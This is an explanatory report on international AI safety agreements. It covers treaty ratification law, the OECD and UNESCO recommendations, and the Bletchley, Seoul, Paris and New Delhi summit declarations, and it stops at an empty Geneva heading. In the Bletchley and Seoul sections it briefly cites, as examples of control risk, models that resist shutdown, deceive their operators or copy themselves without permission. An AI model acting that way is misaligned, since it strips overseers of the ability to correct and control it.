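# International agreements on AI safety: what they bind states to, who has ratified them, and what a binding AI Safety Accord could build on

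## How states commit themselves: declarations, signatures and ratification

International agreements on AI safety are texts in which governments jointly state how they mean to limit the harm that artificial intelligence might do. They have grown in number since 2019. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists, among others, the 2019 AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mainly wealthy market economies; a 2021 recommendation on AI ethics from UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture; a 2023 code of conduct from the G7 group of large economies; and a 2024 Framework Convention from the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 European states. Only the Framework Convention is a treaty. States began signing it in 2024, but it is not yet in force. The others are what lawyers call soft law, meaning that they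 guide conduct without creating legal duties.

News reports tend to say that a country has "signed" an agreement, whether it is a political declaration or a treaty, but the legal effects are very different. Governments that signed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, a political declaration on AI risk, took on no legal duty. A government that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it has one narrow duty. The treaty's full duties apply only once the state has ratified it and it has entered into force, which can be years later.

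### What makes a text a treaty

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1980) sets out the rules on treaties and is itself a treaty. Under Article 2, a treaty is a written agreement between states that is "governed by international law", whatever its title. A company's pledge to a government therefore falls outside the definition, however firm its wording.

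Most disputes are about whether an agreement is "governed by international law". According to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*, this means that the states must have intended to create legal rights and duties. An agreement's title is weak evidence of that intention. "Accord" is one of many names in use, and none has a fixed legal meaning. States often choose "declaration" to avoid binding themselves, as with the 1992 Rio Declaration on environment and development, but the 1984 Joint Declaration between Britain and China on Hong Kong is a treaty.

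Whether states intended to bind themselves legally usually has to be inferred from an agreement's wording. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, point to the language of obligation, a clause on ratification and a requirement to register the text with the United Nations. By contrast, the states behind the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War agreement on security and human rights, specified that it could not be registered. A significant agreement between states is presumed to be binding if it does not address the matter, so governments that want no legal duty have good reason to include a disclaimer.

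The Convention covers only treaties between states, which leaves out the European Union. A 1986 convention extends the rules to international organisations, but it had not entered into force when the United Nations published its guide in 1999. The United Nations Treaty Collection lists 44 parties to the 1986 convention. That total includes organisations, whose ratifications do not count toward the number of states the convention needs to enter into force.

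The United States has never ratified the 1969 Convention either. Mulligan's report for Congress, *International Law and Agreements* (2023), says that American courts and the executive branch nonetheless treat it as a statement of customary law on many points. Customary law is law that arises from the consistent practice of states. A former official told senators in 2016 that the Senate disagrees with that view in important respects.

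### From negotiation to entry into force

Negotiators need authority from their governments, normally in a document called full powers. Presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers can act without one. After drafting, the states adopt the text. Article 9 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires the consent of every state that took part in the drafting. At an international conference, two-thirds of the states present and voting are enough, unless the same majority chooses another rule. Adoption settles the wording but does not oblige any state to carry it out. Authentication, often by initialling or signature, then makes the text definitive, so no state can alter it alone.

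Articles 11 to 16 let states choose how they consent to be bound. Signature alone can be enough if the treaty says so or the negotiators agreed to it, and governments conclude many routine bilateral agreements this way. Large multilateral treaties usually make signature subject to ratification. In that case, signature expresses willingness to continue the process but does not establish consent, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*.

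Signing a treaty does have one legal effect. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. If a treaty required states to have AI models tested before release, a signatory would not have to test anything yet. But if the treaty instead froze the size of AI training projects at the level reached on the day it entered into force, a signatory that rushed through an enormous project beforehand would come much closer to a violation. This limited duty also applies to states that have ratified a treaty and are waiting for it to enter into force, provided the wait is not unduly long.

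The interval between signature and ratification gives governments time to obtain domestic approval and pass whatever laws the treaty requires, according to the United Nations Treaty Collection. Ratification in the Convention's sense is an international act by the state, although newspapers often use the word for a parliament's approval. To ratify, the state hands over a formal instrument, usually to a depositary, the government or organisation that keeps the treaty's records. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, the state's consent to be bound dates from the instrument's exchange, deposit or notification (Article 16), so a favourable vote in parliament alone does not bind the state. States that did not sign in time can often accede later, with the same effect as ratification.

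After depositing its ratification, a state may still have to wait for the treaty to enter into force. A treaty enters into force under its own terms or, if it has no terms on this, when all the negotiating states have consented to be bound (Article 24). Many treaties require a fixed number of ratifications, and some also require that certain kinds of state be among them. An AI treaty could require ratification by the countries where the leading developers are based. Negotiating states can agree to apply a treaty provisionally until it enters into force.

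The Vienna Convention is a fair example of the delays between signature, ratification and entry into force. It was open for signature from May 1969 to April 1970. Britain deposited its ratification on 25 June 1971, but the Convention did not enter into force until 27 January 1980. For the more than eight years in between, Britain was what Article 2 calls a contracting state, meaning one that has consented to be bound. It became a party only when the Convention was in force for it.

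Article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires parties to perform a treaty in good faith, and Article 27 bars them from citing domestic law to excuse a failure to do so. A state may enter a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes the effect of certain provisions for that state, unless the treaty forbids it or it would undercut the treaty's purpose. A list of parties therefore does not fully show what each state is bound to do.

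### Domestic approval in the United States, Britain, the European Union and China

An American president can ratify a treaty, as US law defines the term, only after two-thirds of the Senate consents, so 34 senators can block it if all 100 vote. The Senate can also attach conditions, which the president must accept to ratify the treaty. Mulligan cites estimates that more than 90 per cent of US international agreements are instead executive agreements, which bind the country internationally without going to the Senate as treaties. Some rest on legislation passed by both houses of Congress, as the North American Free Trade Agreement did, some on an earlier treaty, and others on the president's own constitutional powers.

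No court has set out which subjects require a treaty, so whether an AI agreement would need to be one is open to argument. President Obama joined the Paris climate agreement by executive agreement, and his critics disputed his authority to do so. Congress would have a role whichever route was chosen. Many provisions take effect in American courts only after Congress legislates, and new duties on AI developers might well be among them. Congress can also override an agreement with a later statute. The American Society of International Law's *International Agreements and U.S. Law* notes that this would put the country in breach of its obligation to its treaty partners.

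In Britain, the government can ratify a treaty without a parliamentary vote in favour. Under the *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010*, it lays the treaty before Parliament and may ratify after 21 sitting days if neither house has objected. If only the House of Lords objects, ministers can still ratify after making a statement explaining why. If the House of Commons objects, the ministers' statement starts a second period of 21 sitting days, in which the Commons can object again, according to UK Parliament's procedural guide, *Treaty*. Ministers can also decide to ratify without laying the treaty at all, according to UK Parliament's *Treaties subject to the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 Clocks*. Before the Act, a convention known as the Ponsonby Rule gave Parliament the same 21 days but no legal means of stopping ratification.

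Under Article 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the Council, where national ministers sit, authorises the negotiation, then the signature, then the conclusion of an agreement. Conclusion is the EU's counterpart to ratification. The European Parliament must consent if the agreement covers a field in which it legislates jointly with the Council. The two legislated jointly on the EU's AI Act, so an agreement on the same subject would probably need Parliament's consent. National security remains the responsibility of the member states, so an agreement that covered it could also require them to ratify separately.

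Under China's constitution, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify treaties and important agreements, and the president then ratifies them in line with its decision. The State Council, the central government, approves many lesser agreements itself. On paper, an agreement therefore faces fewer separate vetoes in China than in the United States or the European Union, but that is little evidence of whether China's leaders would want one.

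### Measuring how far a text binds

Ratification determines whether a treaty binds a state, but a binding treaty can still require very little. Abbott and colleagues therefore score agreements on three scales. Obligation is how far states are legally bound. Precision is how clearly the rules describe the conduct they require. Delegation is how much authority states have given third parties, such as courts or international organisations, to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes or make further rules.

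An agreement can score high on one of the three scales (obligation, precision and delegation) and low on another. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property scores high on all three. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water is binding and quite precise but delegates almost nothing. The Helsinki Final Act was moderately precise and deliberately not binding. The overall ranking of agreements gives obligation the most weight, then delegation, then precision. The scales measure only an agreement's form. A declaration can have exactly the same content as a treaty, and a high score does not show that states comply.

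The table applies their indicators to one invented promise about AI testing. The wordings and the scores are illustrative.

| Wording | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We resolve to work together on the safe testing of the most capable AI models." | Low: a statement of political will | Low: no conduct would clearly break it | Low: at most, a forum for further talks |
| "States should require developers to test every model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations for the dangers listed in the annex, and publish the results." | Low: a recommendation | High: compliance is checkable | Low: each state reports on itself |
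| "Each party shall prohibit the release of any such model until it passes the tests in the annex, subject to inspection by the treaty's secretariat." | High, once the treaty is in force | High | Moderate: inspectors can check but cannot rule on a breach |

The "states should" version has some value because an outsider could publicly hold a government to it, which is impossible with "we resolve to". The score for delegation in the "each party shall" version is less obvious. Inspection may not earn a high score, because an inspector who can only report has much less authority than a court whose decisions bind. If the parties inspected one another, no third party would be involved. Abbott and colleagues give the arms control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union a low score on delegation.

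Drafters can also use the word "shall" but weaken the obligation that follows it. The UN climate convention requires parties to act after considering their national priorities and circumstances. The articles of the International Monetary Fund require members only to "endeavor" to follow certain policies. Most arms control agreements let a party withdraw if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Governments that see AI as a military asset would very likely ask for the same clause.

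A more precise rule is not always more restrictive. Abbott and colleagues give the example of motorists who normally drive at 50 miles an hour, whom a sign reading "drive slowly" may slow more than a limit of 55. Similarly, a testing rule that begins at 10²⁶ operations exempts a developer who stops just short of that number. Precision can also limit delegation, as *The Concept of International Delegation* points out, because an exact rule leaves less for a court or agency to decide. For a technology that changes quickly, a vague rule might bind more effectively than a long, detailed annex, but governments would first have to trust the body that interprets it.

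### Soft law: the arguments for and against

Governments often choose weaker forms of commitment. *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) acknowledges the advantages of precise, binding and delegated rules, but stresses that states, firms and activists often prefer softer ones. One reason is that a political declaration needs no ratification, so it can take effect on the day leaders endorse it. A non-binding text may also be the only one that all states will accept when they disagree about the norms or guard their autonomy closely.

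The best argument against putting AI rules in a treaty is probably that treaties are hard to revise. Scholefield and colleagues cite researchers who want the technical thresholds in AI rules updated as often as every couple of months, and the treaty amendment process is not designed for such frequent changes. Under Article 40 of the Vienna Convention, unless the treaty provides otherwise, an amendment does not bind a party that declines it, so two versions of the rules can apply side by side. A framework convention reduces the problem by setting general duties and leaving the detail to later protocols, but each new protocol ordinarily needs its own ratifications.

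When governments repeatedly endorse a non-binding text, it also shapes what they expect of one another and can contribute to binding law, either as custom or through a later treaty.

The case against soft law is that a state can break its word without legal consequences. Other governments can complain and apply political pressure, but they have no legal claim. A state injured by the breach of a treaty, by contrast, can demand reparation, use any dispute procedure that both sides have accepted and, within limits, retaliate. If the treaty is bilateral and the breach is serious enough, Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties also lets the injured state suspend or terminate it.

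It is not clear how much this matters for AI safety. Only an injured state has standing to complain, and it is hard to say who is injured when a country releases an untested model that has not yet harmed anyone. Suspending the agreement is also a poor remedy, because the other parties gain no safety by dropping their own tests. Abbott and colleagues leave open whether binding form changes behaviour much without strong delegation. They observe only that states word their agreements with great care, which suggests that states think it does. The objection to soft law is therefore strongest where the binding alternative includes a body that can investigate and decide.

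### Frontier AI and the proposed AI Safety Accord

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, those that can each handle many kinds of task. A model leaves the category when enough better ones appear. Regulators need a criterion they can measure, and lawmakers have mostly used the amount of computation that goes into training a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A 2023 order by President Biden, since revoked, imposed reporting duties above 10²⁶. Scholefield and colleagues found that most treaty proposals set lower thresholds, from 10²¹ to 10²⁵, a ten-thousandfold range.

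A fixed threshold for training computation becomes outdated as AI advances. A model above the threshold stays above it after its rivals have overtaken it, while better training methods can give dangerous abilities to models below it. Training computation tends to rise with capability, but this is only an observed pattern. Scholefield and colleagues treat the threshold as an initial filter to identify models for closer scrutiny.

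The proposed AI Safety Accord is a working label for a possible binding agreement between states on AI safety, not the name of an existing treaty. To qualify, a text would have to create legal duties for its parties and enter into force, whether it was called an accord, a convention or a declaration. Political declarations and company pledges do not qualify, although an accord could borrow their wording. The definition leaves open what the accord would require. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which government AI safety institutes, the bodies that test advanced models, would oversee audits with authority to pause development. Governments would delegate a lot of authority under that treaty. An accord that only required each party to test models under its own laws would be equally binding once in force, but governments would give up far less control.

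## The OECD and UNESCO recommendations on AI

The OECD adopted the first intergovernmental text on AI in May 2019, and UNESCO followed in November 2021. Both texts are recommendations, so governments cannot ratify them. They apply to each organisation's member states, and non-members can also choose to adhere to the OECD's. Both rely on reporting and comparison between countries instead of legal enforcement. Both were adopted before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and neither sets separate rules for frontier AI.

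### The five OECD principles

A group of more than 50 experts from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society worked on the principles between September 2018 and February 2019. Ministers adopted the result that May as the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). As revised in 2024, the principles are:

- Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being. AI should benefit people and the planet, for instance by reducing inequality and protecting the environment.
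- Respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy. Organisations that build or operate AI should keep humans able to oversee it and should guard against misuse.
- Transparency and explainability. People should know when they are dealing with an AI system, and those it affects adversely should get enough information to challenge its output.
- Robustness, security and safety. Systems should not pose unreasonable risks in normal use, foreseeable misuse or other adverse conditions.
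- Accountability. Organisations should keep datasets, processes and decisions traceable, and should manage risks at every stage of a system's life.

Five further recommendations are that governments invest in AI research, support shared data and computing infrastructure, adapt their regulation, prepare workers and cooperate internationally. Much of this is meant to promote AI, and a government could follow most of it without restricting any developer.

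The OECD revised the text in May 2024, mainly to take account of generative AI, and added language on disinformation, misuse and environmental sustainability. For AI safety, the most important addition is a clause under the fourth principle, which calls for mechanisms that let people override, repair or shut down systems that risk undue harm or "exhibit undesired behaviour". This comes close to addressing the concern that an advanced model might act against its operators' wishes. But the mechanisms need only be in place "as appropriate", and the clause includes no test, no capability threshold and no body to judge compliance, so a developer could claim to satisfy it with almost any off switch. The clause would score low on all three of Abbott and colleagues' scales (obligation, precision and delegation).

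### Adherence instead of ratification

An OECD Recommendation is adopted by the organisation's Council. It is not legally binding, and states do not ratify it. The OECD describes it as a political commitment, with an expectation that adherents "will do their best to implement" the principles. Members could have chosen a binding instrument for AI but did not. A Council Decision legally binds every member that does not abstain, and governments have also negotiated binding international agreements within the OECD.

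All 38 OECD members adhere to the OECD Recommendation on AI, and other countries can choose to join. The OECD's *Report on the Implementation of the OECD Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) listed eight non-members that had joined by December 2023: Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine. The OECD more recently counted 47 adherents. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, divides the same total into 38 members and nine partner economies. Saudi Arabia, which joined in June 2025, would be the ninth. However, Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025) described it as one of ten non-member adherents, which would bring the total to 48.

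China is not an adherent, but it has accepted much of the Recommendation's content. At their Osaka summit in June 2019, the leaders of the G20, which includes China, India and Russia, welcomed a set of AI principles drawn from it. The G20 principles are not binding either, and welcoming them did not make those countries adherents.

The Council instructs its Digital Policy Committee to report on the Recommendation's implementation, but adherents do not have to file compliance reports. The committee's first report came in April 2024, just inside the five-year deadline. The next is due by May 2029, five years after the 2024 revision. After that, the committee can wait up to ten years between reports, which is a very long time for this technology. Between reports, the OECD relies on a survey. Twice a year, it invites contact points in about 70 jurisdictions to report their AI policies, and it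 publishes the answers in a database.

This arrangement depends on peer pressure, which should embarrass governments that have done little, but only if others can see and easily compare their records. In its account of what adherents reported in 2024, the OECD named countries that had built on the principles but described those that had difficulties only as "some Adherents". Several governments asked for benchmarking and better monitoring. The OECD (2026) has since published *The OECD.AI Index*, which combines indicators of national AI capabilities with progress in implementing the Recommendation. The index makes comparison easier, but because it includes capabilities, it may reward a country for having more AI even if that AI is no safer.

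### Whether adherents changed their policies

The OECD reported that 41 of the 46 adherents had a national AI strategy by early 2024 and that three more were preparing one. Only a few countries had one in 2017. The policy database held 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions, and 850 of these came from the adherents and the European Union. They averaged about 18 initiatives each, compared with about seven for each of the other jurisdictions.

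These figures are weak evidence that the Recommendation changed anything. Canada, France and Germany published AI strategies in 2017 and 2018, before the principles existed, yet they count toward the 41. Adherents are also mostly wealthy countries, which would probably have more AI policies anyway and more officials to report them. Governments describe their own initiatives, and a research subsidy counts as implementation just as a safety rule does. Isolating the Recommendation's effect would require tracking adherents and similar non-adherents from before 2019, but the OECD had no such comparison group.

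National documents that draw on the principles are better evidence. Italy, Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye told the OECD they had used the principles in their national strategies. Denmark and Ireland put them into guidelines for the public sector, and Mexico used them in recommendations on personal data. This shows that officials found the text useful, although they might have adopted similar policies without it.

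The OECD also sent delegates a questionnaire in December 2023. Most of the adherents that replied reported positive effects, but only seventeen respondents answered a question about the opportunities of generative AI, and only seven answered the corresponding question about its risks. The main complaint was that the principles were too general to turn into practical measures. Several adherents thought that managing the risks would also require regulation or other measures, and one wanted more work on whether the principles are effective against the risks of frontier AI. In June 2026, the OECD responded to the demand for practical help with a policy toolkit that gives governments examples of how others have applied the principles.

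### How the OECD's definition of AI entered binding law

The Recommendation has most clearly influenced binding law through its definition of an AI system. The OECD defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions, recommendations, decisions or content, that can influence physical or virtual environments. The system's objectives may be explicit or implicit, and AI systems vary in how autonomous they are and how far they adapt after deployment. Inference separates AI from ordinary software. A payroll program applies tax rules that its programmers wrote, whereas a modern spam filter has learned from examples which messages to block.

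The original 2019 definition referred to objectives set by humans and did not mention content. It fit a system that scores loan applications better than it fit a chatbot, which produces text and whose objectives nobody has fully specified. In November 2023 the Council therefore added "content" and allowed for implicit objectives. It also replaced "real" environments with "physical" ones.

At the time, the EU was in the last weeks of negotiating its AI Act, and the Council of Europe was drafting its convention. Both adopted the new definition. The AI Act, which became law in 2024, keeps most of the wording but requires a system to have some degree of autonomy to count as AI. The convention's definition is almost identical to the OECD's. According to the OECD, the United States and the United Nations also use the definition in legislation or guidance.

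Soft law can therefore supply the wording of a treaty. In this case, the convention opened for signature less than a year after the revision. Other international processes also influenced the OECD, which changed "real" to "physical" partly to align its text with theirs. The governments that borrowed the OECD's wording were already familiar with it, because 24 of the EU's 27 member states had adhered to the Recommendation by the end of 2023.

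A definition is also relatively easy to borrow, since it imposes no duty by itself. An AI Safety Accord could reuse this one and avoid a long argument about what AI is. But the definition covers spam filters as well as the most capable models, so negotiators would still have to agree on a threshold for the systems they wanted to control.

### UNESCO's recommendation and its reporting duty

UNESCO's 193 member states unanimously approved the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021, according to the UN Development Programme's *Bangladesh Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025). The Recommendation is broader than the OECD text and covers eleven policy areas, including education, culture, gender, health and the environment. It gives no single definition of AI, on the grounds that any definition would have to change as the technology does.

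UNESCO's text is also more specific on some questions. It rules out using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance, and it reserves decisions over life and death for humans. Some of the governments that approved it run extensive surveillance programmes, which suggests that governments see little risk in accepting a recommendation.

UNESCO can also adopt conventions, which require a two-thirds majority in its General Conference and bind only the states that ratify them. A recommendation needs a simple majority and is addressed to every member. Under Articles IV and VIII of UNESCO's constitution, members must submit each recommendation to their competent authorities within a year and later report on the action they have taken. The constitution is a treaty, so these procedural duties are legally binding even though the Recommendation is not. They give UNESCO's members more obligations than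 the OECD's adherents have, though a government could meet the reporting duty by stating that it had taken no action.

### Readiness assessments

UNESCO's main tool for putting the Recommendation into practice is its Readiness Assessment Methodology, which it developed at its members' request and launched in Prague in December 2022. An assessment examines a country's laws, society, economy, research and education, and technical infrastructure to establish how prepared the country is and where it needs help.

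About 50 countries were using UNESCO's assessment methodology, 14 of them in Latin America, according to an undated article on indicelatam.cl, the website of a Latin American AI index. That figure is only about a quarter of UNESCO's members, and it includes countries that had not finished their assessments. Chile was the first country to finish and publish one. A Chilean consulting firm hired by UNESCO worked on it with the government and took less than a year. Saudi Arabia's assessment followed in December 2024 and Bangladesh's in November 2025.

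The findings are mostly about national capacity. India's assessment drew on consultations with more than 600 people and organisations and covered governance, workforce skills and infrastructure, according to Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India’s progress and gaps in ethical AI*. Assessors credited El Salvador with strong data protection and cybersecurity laws, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador*. These findings can help a ministry decide what to do next, but they do not establish whether the Recommendation changed policy, because showing any change would require a second assessment. UNESCO also works with the government being assessed, which gives it access to officials and data but probably makes harsh conclusions less likely. The methodology does not test AI models, so a country could do well while its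 developers released dangerous ones.

### The United States' withdrawal from UNESCO

The United States left UNESCO at the end of 2018, so it was not a member when UNESCO adopted the Recommendation. It rejoined in July 2023, which brought it under the constitution's reporting duty. In July 2025, the Trump administration announced that the country would leave again at the end of December 2026.

The United States' withdrawal from UNESCO does not change the Recommendation or other members' obligations under it. The withdrawal also ends no substantive legal obligation on AI for the United States, because the Recommendation never created one. But UNESCO will no longer be able to require a report from the country where OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are based.

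The United States still adheres to the OECD principles. China belongs to UNESCO but has not adhered to the OECD text. Once the US withdrawal from UNESCO takes effect, the two governments will share only one of these early texts, the G20's 2019 principles.

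## The Bletchley Declaration and the summits that followed

The Bletchley Declaration, issued at the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, was the first political declaration on frontier AI that both the United States and China endorsed. Summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed, each with its own declaration. Three times as many governments endorsed the New Delhi declaration as the Bletchley one, but it omitted almost all of the earlier language about danger.

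### The risks that governments acknowledged

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) is best known for warning that the most significant capabilities of frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". Governments attributed the danger to misuse and to problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent". Alignment here means that a system does what the people responsible for it want. Using a model to break into a hospital's computers would be misuse, and a model resisting its operators' attempts to shut it down would be a problem of control. Governments thought misuse and control problems arose partly because nobody fully understands what the models can do, and they were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

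The sentence commits governments to less than people often assume. A potential for harm can be very small, and governments did not estimate how likely a catastrophe was or how soon it might come. Nor did they mention human extinction, which some prominent researchers had warned about that spring. But in 2023 many people still dismissed catastrophic risk from AI as science fiction, and the sentence made that position harder for a government to defend in public. It also gave loss of control and misuse equal weight, which was unusual for a diplomatic text.

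Governments defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed "the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". They also included some specialised systems that could cause similar harm, which might cover a tool for designing proteins. The definition now covers many models in ordinary use if "today's" means November 2023, but only a handful at any time if it moves with the technology. This ambiguity matters little in a declaration that imposes no duties, but the parties to a binding accord would have to choose which meaning applies.

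Much of the declaration covers other subjects, including bias, privacy, the gap between rich and poor countries, and AI's benefits for health and education. These passages probably helped win endorsements from countries with no frontier developers, such as Kenya and Rwanda.

### An agenda without deadlines

Governments set themselves a two-part agenda. They would identify the risks that concerned them all and build a shared scientific understanding of them. Each would also write its own policies, which the declaration calls "respective risk-based policies". These were to include more transparency from developers, ways of measuring and testing models, and more expertise inside government. Because the declaration expressly allows approaches to differ with national circumstances and law, two governments could pursue the agenda faithfully and end up with incompatible rules, or one could end up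 with almost no rules.

The Bletchley Declaration is mildly worded. Governments "affirm", "recognise", "welcome" and "note" when they state what they believe, and "resolve" when they turn to action. They resolve to work together, to intensify their cooperation on frontier risks, to support a network of scientific research and to sustain a global dialogue. It is hard to think of an act that would clearly break any of these promises. The most important one is to cooperate in identifying, understanding and, "as appropriate", acting on the risks of frontier AI, and each government decides what is appropriate.

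Governments also asked little of developers. They affirmed that companies building unusually powerful AI systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for making those systems safe, including by testing them. They encouraged these companies to be transparent about their plans for dealing with dangerous capabilities, but did not say that a company should withhold a model that failed a test.

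The declaration's only date for future action is in its closing line, where governments looked forward to meeting again in 2024. It has no capability threshold at which testing becomes necessary, no body to check what governments do, and no penalty for doing nothing. Governments agreed that countries should consider the importance of a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation, but they did not promise to legislate. The declaration scores low on each of Abbott and colleagues' scales of obligation, precision and delegation.

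*Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (UK government, 2023) called the declaration a landmark for recognising a shared consensus on AI's opportunities and risks. The claim concerns only agreement on the problem, and it is reasonable, since governments that disagree about whether a danger exists are unlikely to negotiate limits on it.

### How many countries endorsed it, and China's part

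The count at the summit was 28 countries and the European Union, as the UK government (2023) announced on the day. The figure of 29 in some reports can mean either those 28 countries plus the EU, which the official list includes under "countries represented", or 29 countries without the EU, after New Zealand joined in October 2024. The total with the EU is now 30. "Signatories" is a slightly loose term, since the published text lists those present but has no signatures.

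China was among the countries that first endorsed the declaration. It sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, who spoke at the opening session. Some British politicians criticised the decision to invite China. China's endorsement is the declaration's most valuable feature for anyone who hopes for a binding accord, because it shows that China and the United States could accept the same description of the risk.

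On the second day of the Bletchley summit, a smaller group of governments and companies backed a statement on testing models before release. China was not among them, probably because testers learn where a model is weak and what it can do in areas such as hacking, and few governments want a rival to have that information. An accord that required testing would need a way around this problem, and the summit did not provide one.

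### Seoul and the promise of thresholds

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the next summit in May 2024. Leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024). The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. As the declaration's title suggests, leaders now treated innovation and inclusion as goals alongside safety. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed a separate statement the next day, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). China attended the ministers' meeting but did not endorse their statement.

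The ministers' statement contains the most specific safety language in the series. Ministers said they would work with companies and others to identify thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe unless reduced. Their examples included a model that gave meaningful help to a terrorist group trying to make a chemical or biological weapon, and a model able to evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving its operators or copying itself without permission. They aimed to develop proposals in time for the next summit, in France.

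This was an attempt to fill the largest gap in the Bletchley text. A threshold agreed by 27 governments would still have been voluntary, but it would have defined which abilities count as too dangerous, and treaty drafters could have adopted it much as the Council of Europe adopted the OECD's definition of AI. Companies made their own pledges on thresholds at the same summit, but the governments never published a common set of thresholds.

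### Paris and the two refusals

France and India chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. The event's name no longer included "safety", and the declaration was called the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*. It dealt mainly with access to AI, digital divides, work and energy use. In the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada, "safe" is one of several desirable qualities listed, along with "human-centric" and "ethical". Governments praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety and noted the voluntary commitments made there. They did not adopt the thresholds or repeat the warning of catastrophic harm.

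ThePrint, an Indian news site, reported 58 countries as signatories, plus the EU and the African Union. Climate Action, which organises sustainability events, counted 61 countries and the same two organisations. The counts probably differ because some governments joined after the first list came out. China signed, but the United States and Britain refused.

A British government spokesperson said that Britain agreed with much of the statement but thought it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little to address the harder questions of national security. The United States' objections have to be inferred mainly from Vice President JD Vance's speech to the summit, in which he said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Taken at face value, the two countries refused to sign for nearly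 opposite reasons, since Britain thought the statement did too little about security and the United States feared restrictions. Some critics suspected that Britain refused in order to stay close to the new American administration, which the British government denied.

Even a text this weak needed formal approval within the EU. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) shows officials arranging that approval a week before the summit. They filed the statement as a non-binding instrument ("NBI"), so the EU did not follow the procedure for concluding treaties or hold a vote in the European Parliament.

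### New Delhi and the disappearance of risk

India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026 produced the New Delhi Declaration, the most widely endorsed agreement so far. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported 88 endorsing countries and organisations when the text came out, a day later than expected. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported 91 three days after that. The Indian Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 92 endorsers: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. They include the United States, Britain, China, Russia and Iran. Of the countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, only Nigeria and Türkiye are missing.

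The words "safety", "risk" and "frontier" do not appear in the New Delhi text. In the section closest to AI safety, "Secure and Trusted AI", governments recognised the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies that enable innovation. The text calls it "important" to understand "the potential security aspects", whereas the Bletchley text calls it urgent to understand the risks. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in about two pages, mostly describing platforms and guidelines that governments merely "take note" of.

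The United States endorsed the declaration, although American officials at the summit rejected global governance of AI outright. The declaration contained no governance requirements, so there was little contradiction in endorsing it. The return of the United States and Britain is therefore poor evidence that the disagreements from Paris had been resolved. Fortune's reporter found the week "thinner on binding commitments" than on investment.

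| Summit | Endorsers of the governments' text | Notable absences and stated reasons | Safety language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in 2024 | No leading AI power | Warning of "catastrophic" harm from misuse or loss of control |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers: 27 countries and the EU | China endorsed neither text | Promise of proposals on thresholds for severe risk |
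| Paris, February 2025 | 58 to 61 countries, the EU and the African Union | Britain: too little clarity on global governance, too little on national security. United States: Vance attacked excessive regulation | Praise for the earlier summits; no thresholds |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency | Of the Bletchley group, Nigeria and Türkiye | Security and trust; no mention of safety or risk |

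### Geneva, and a second declaration in Paris

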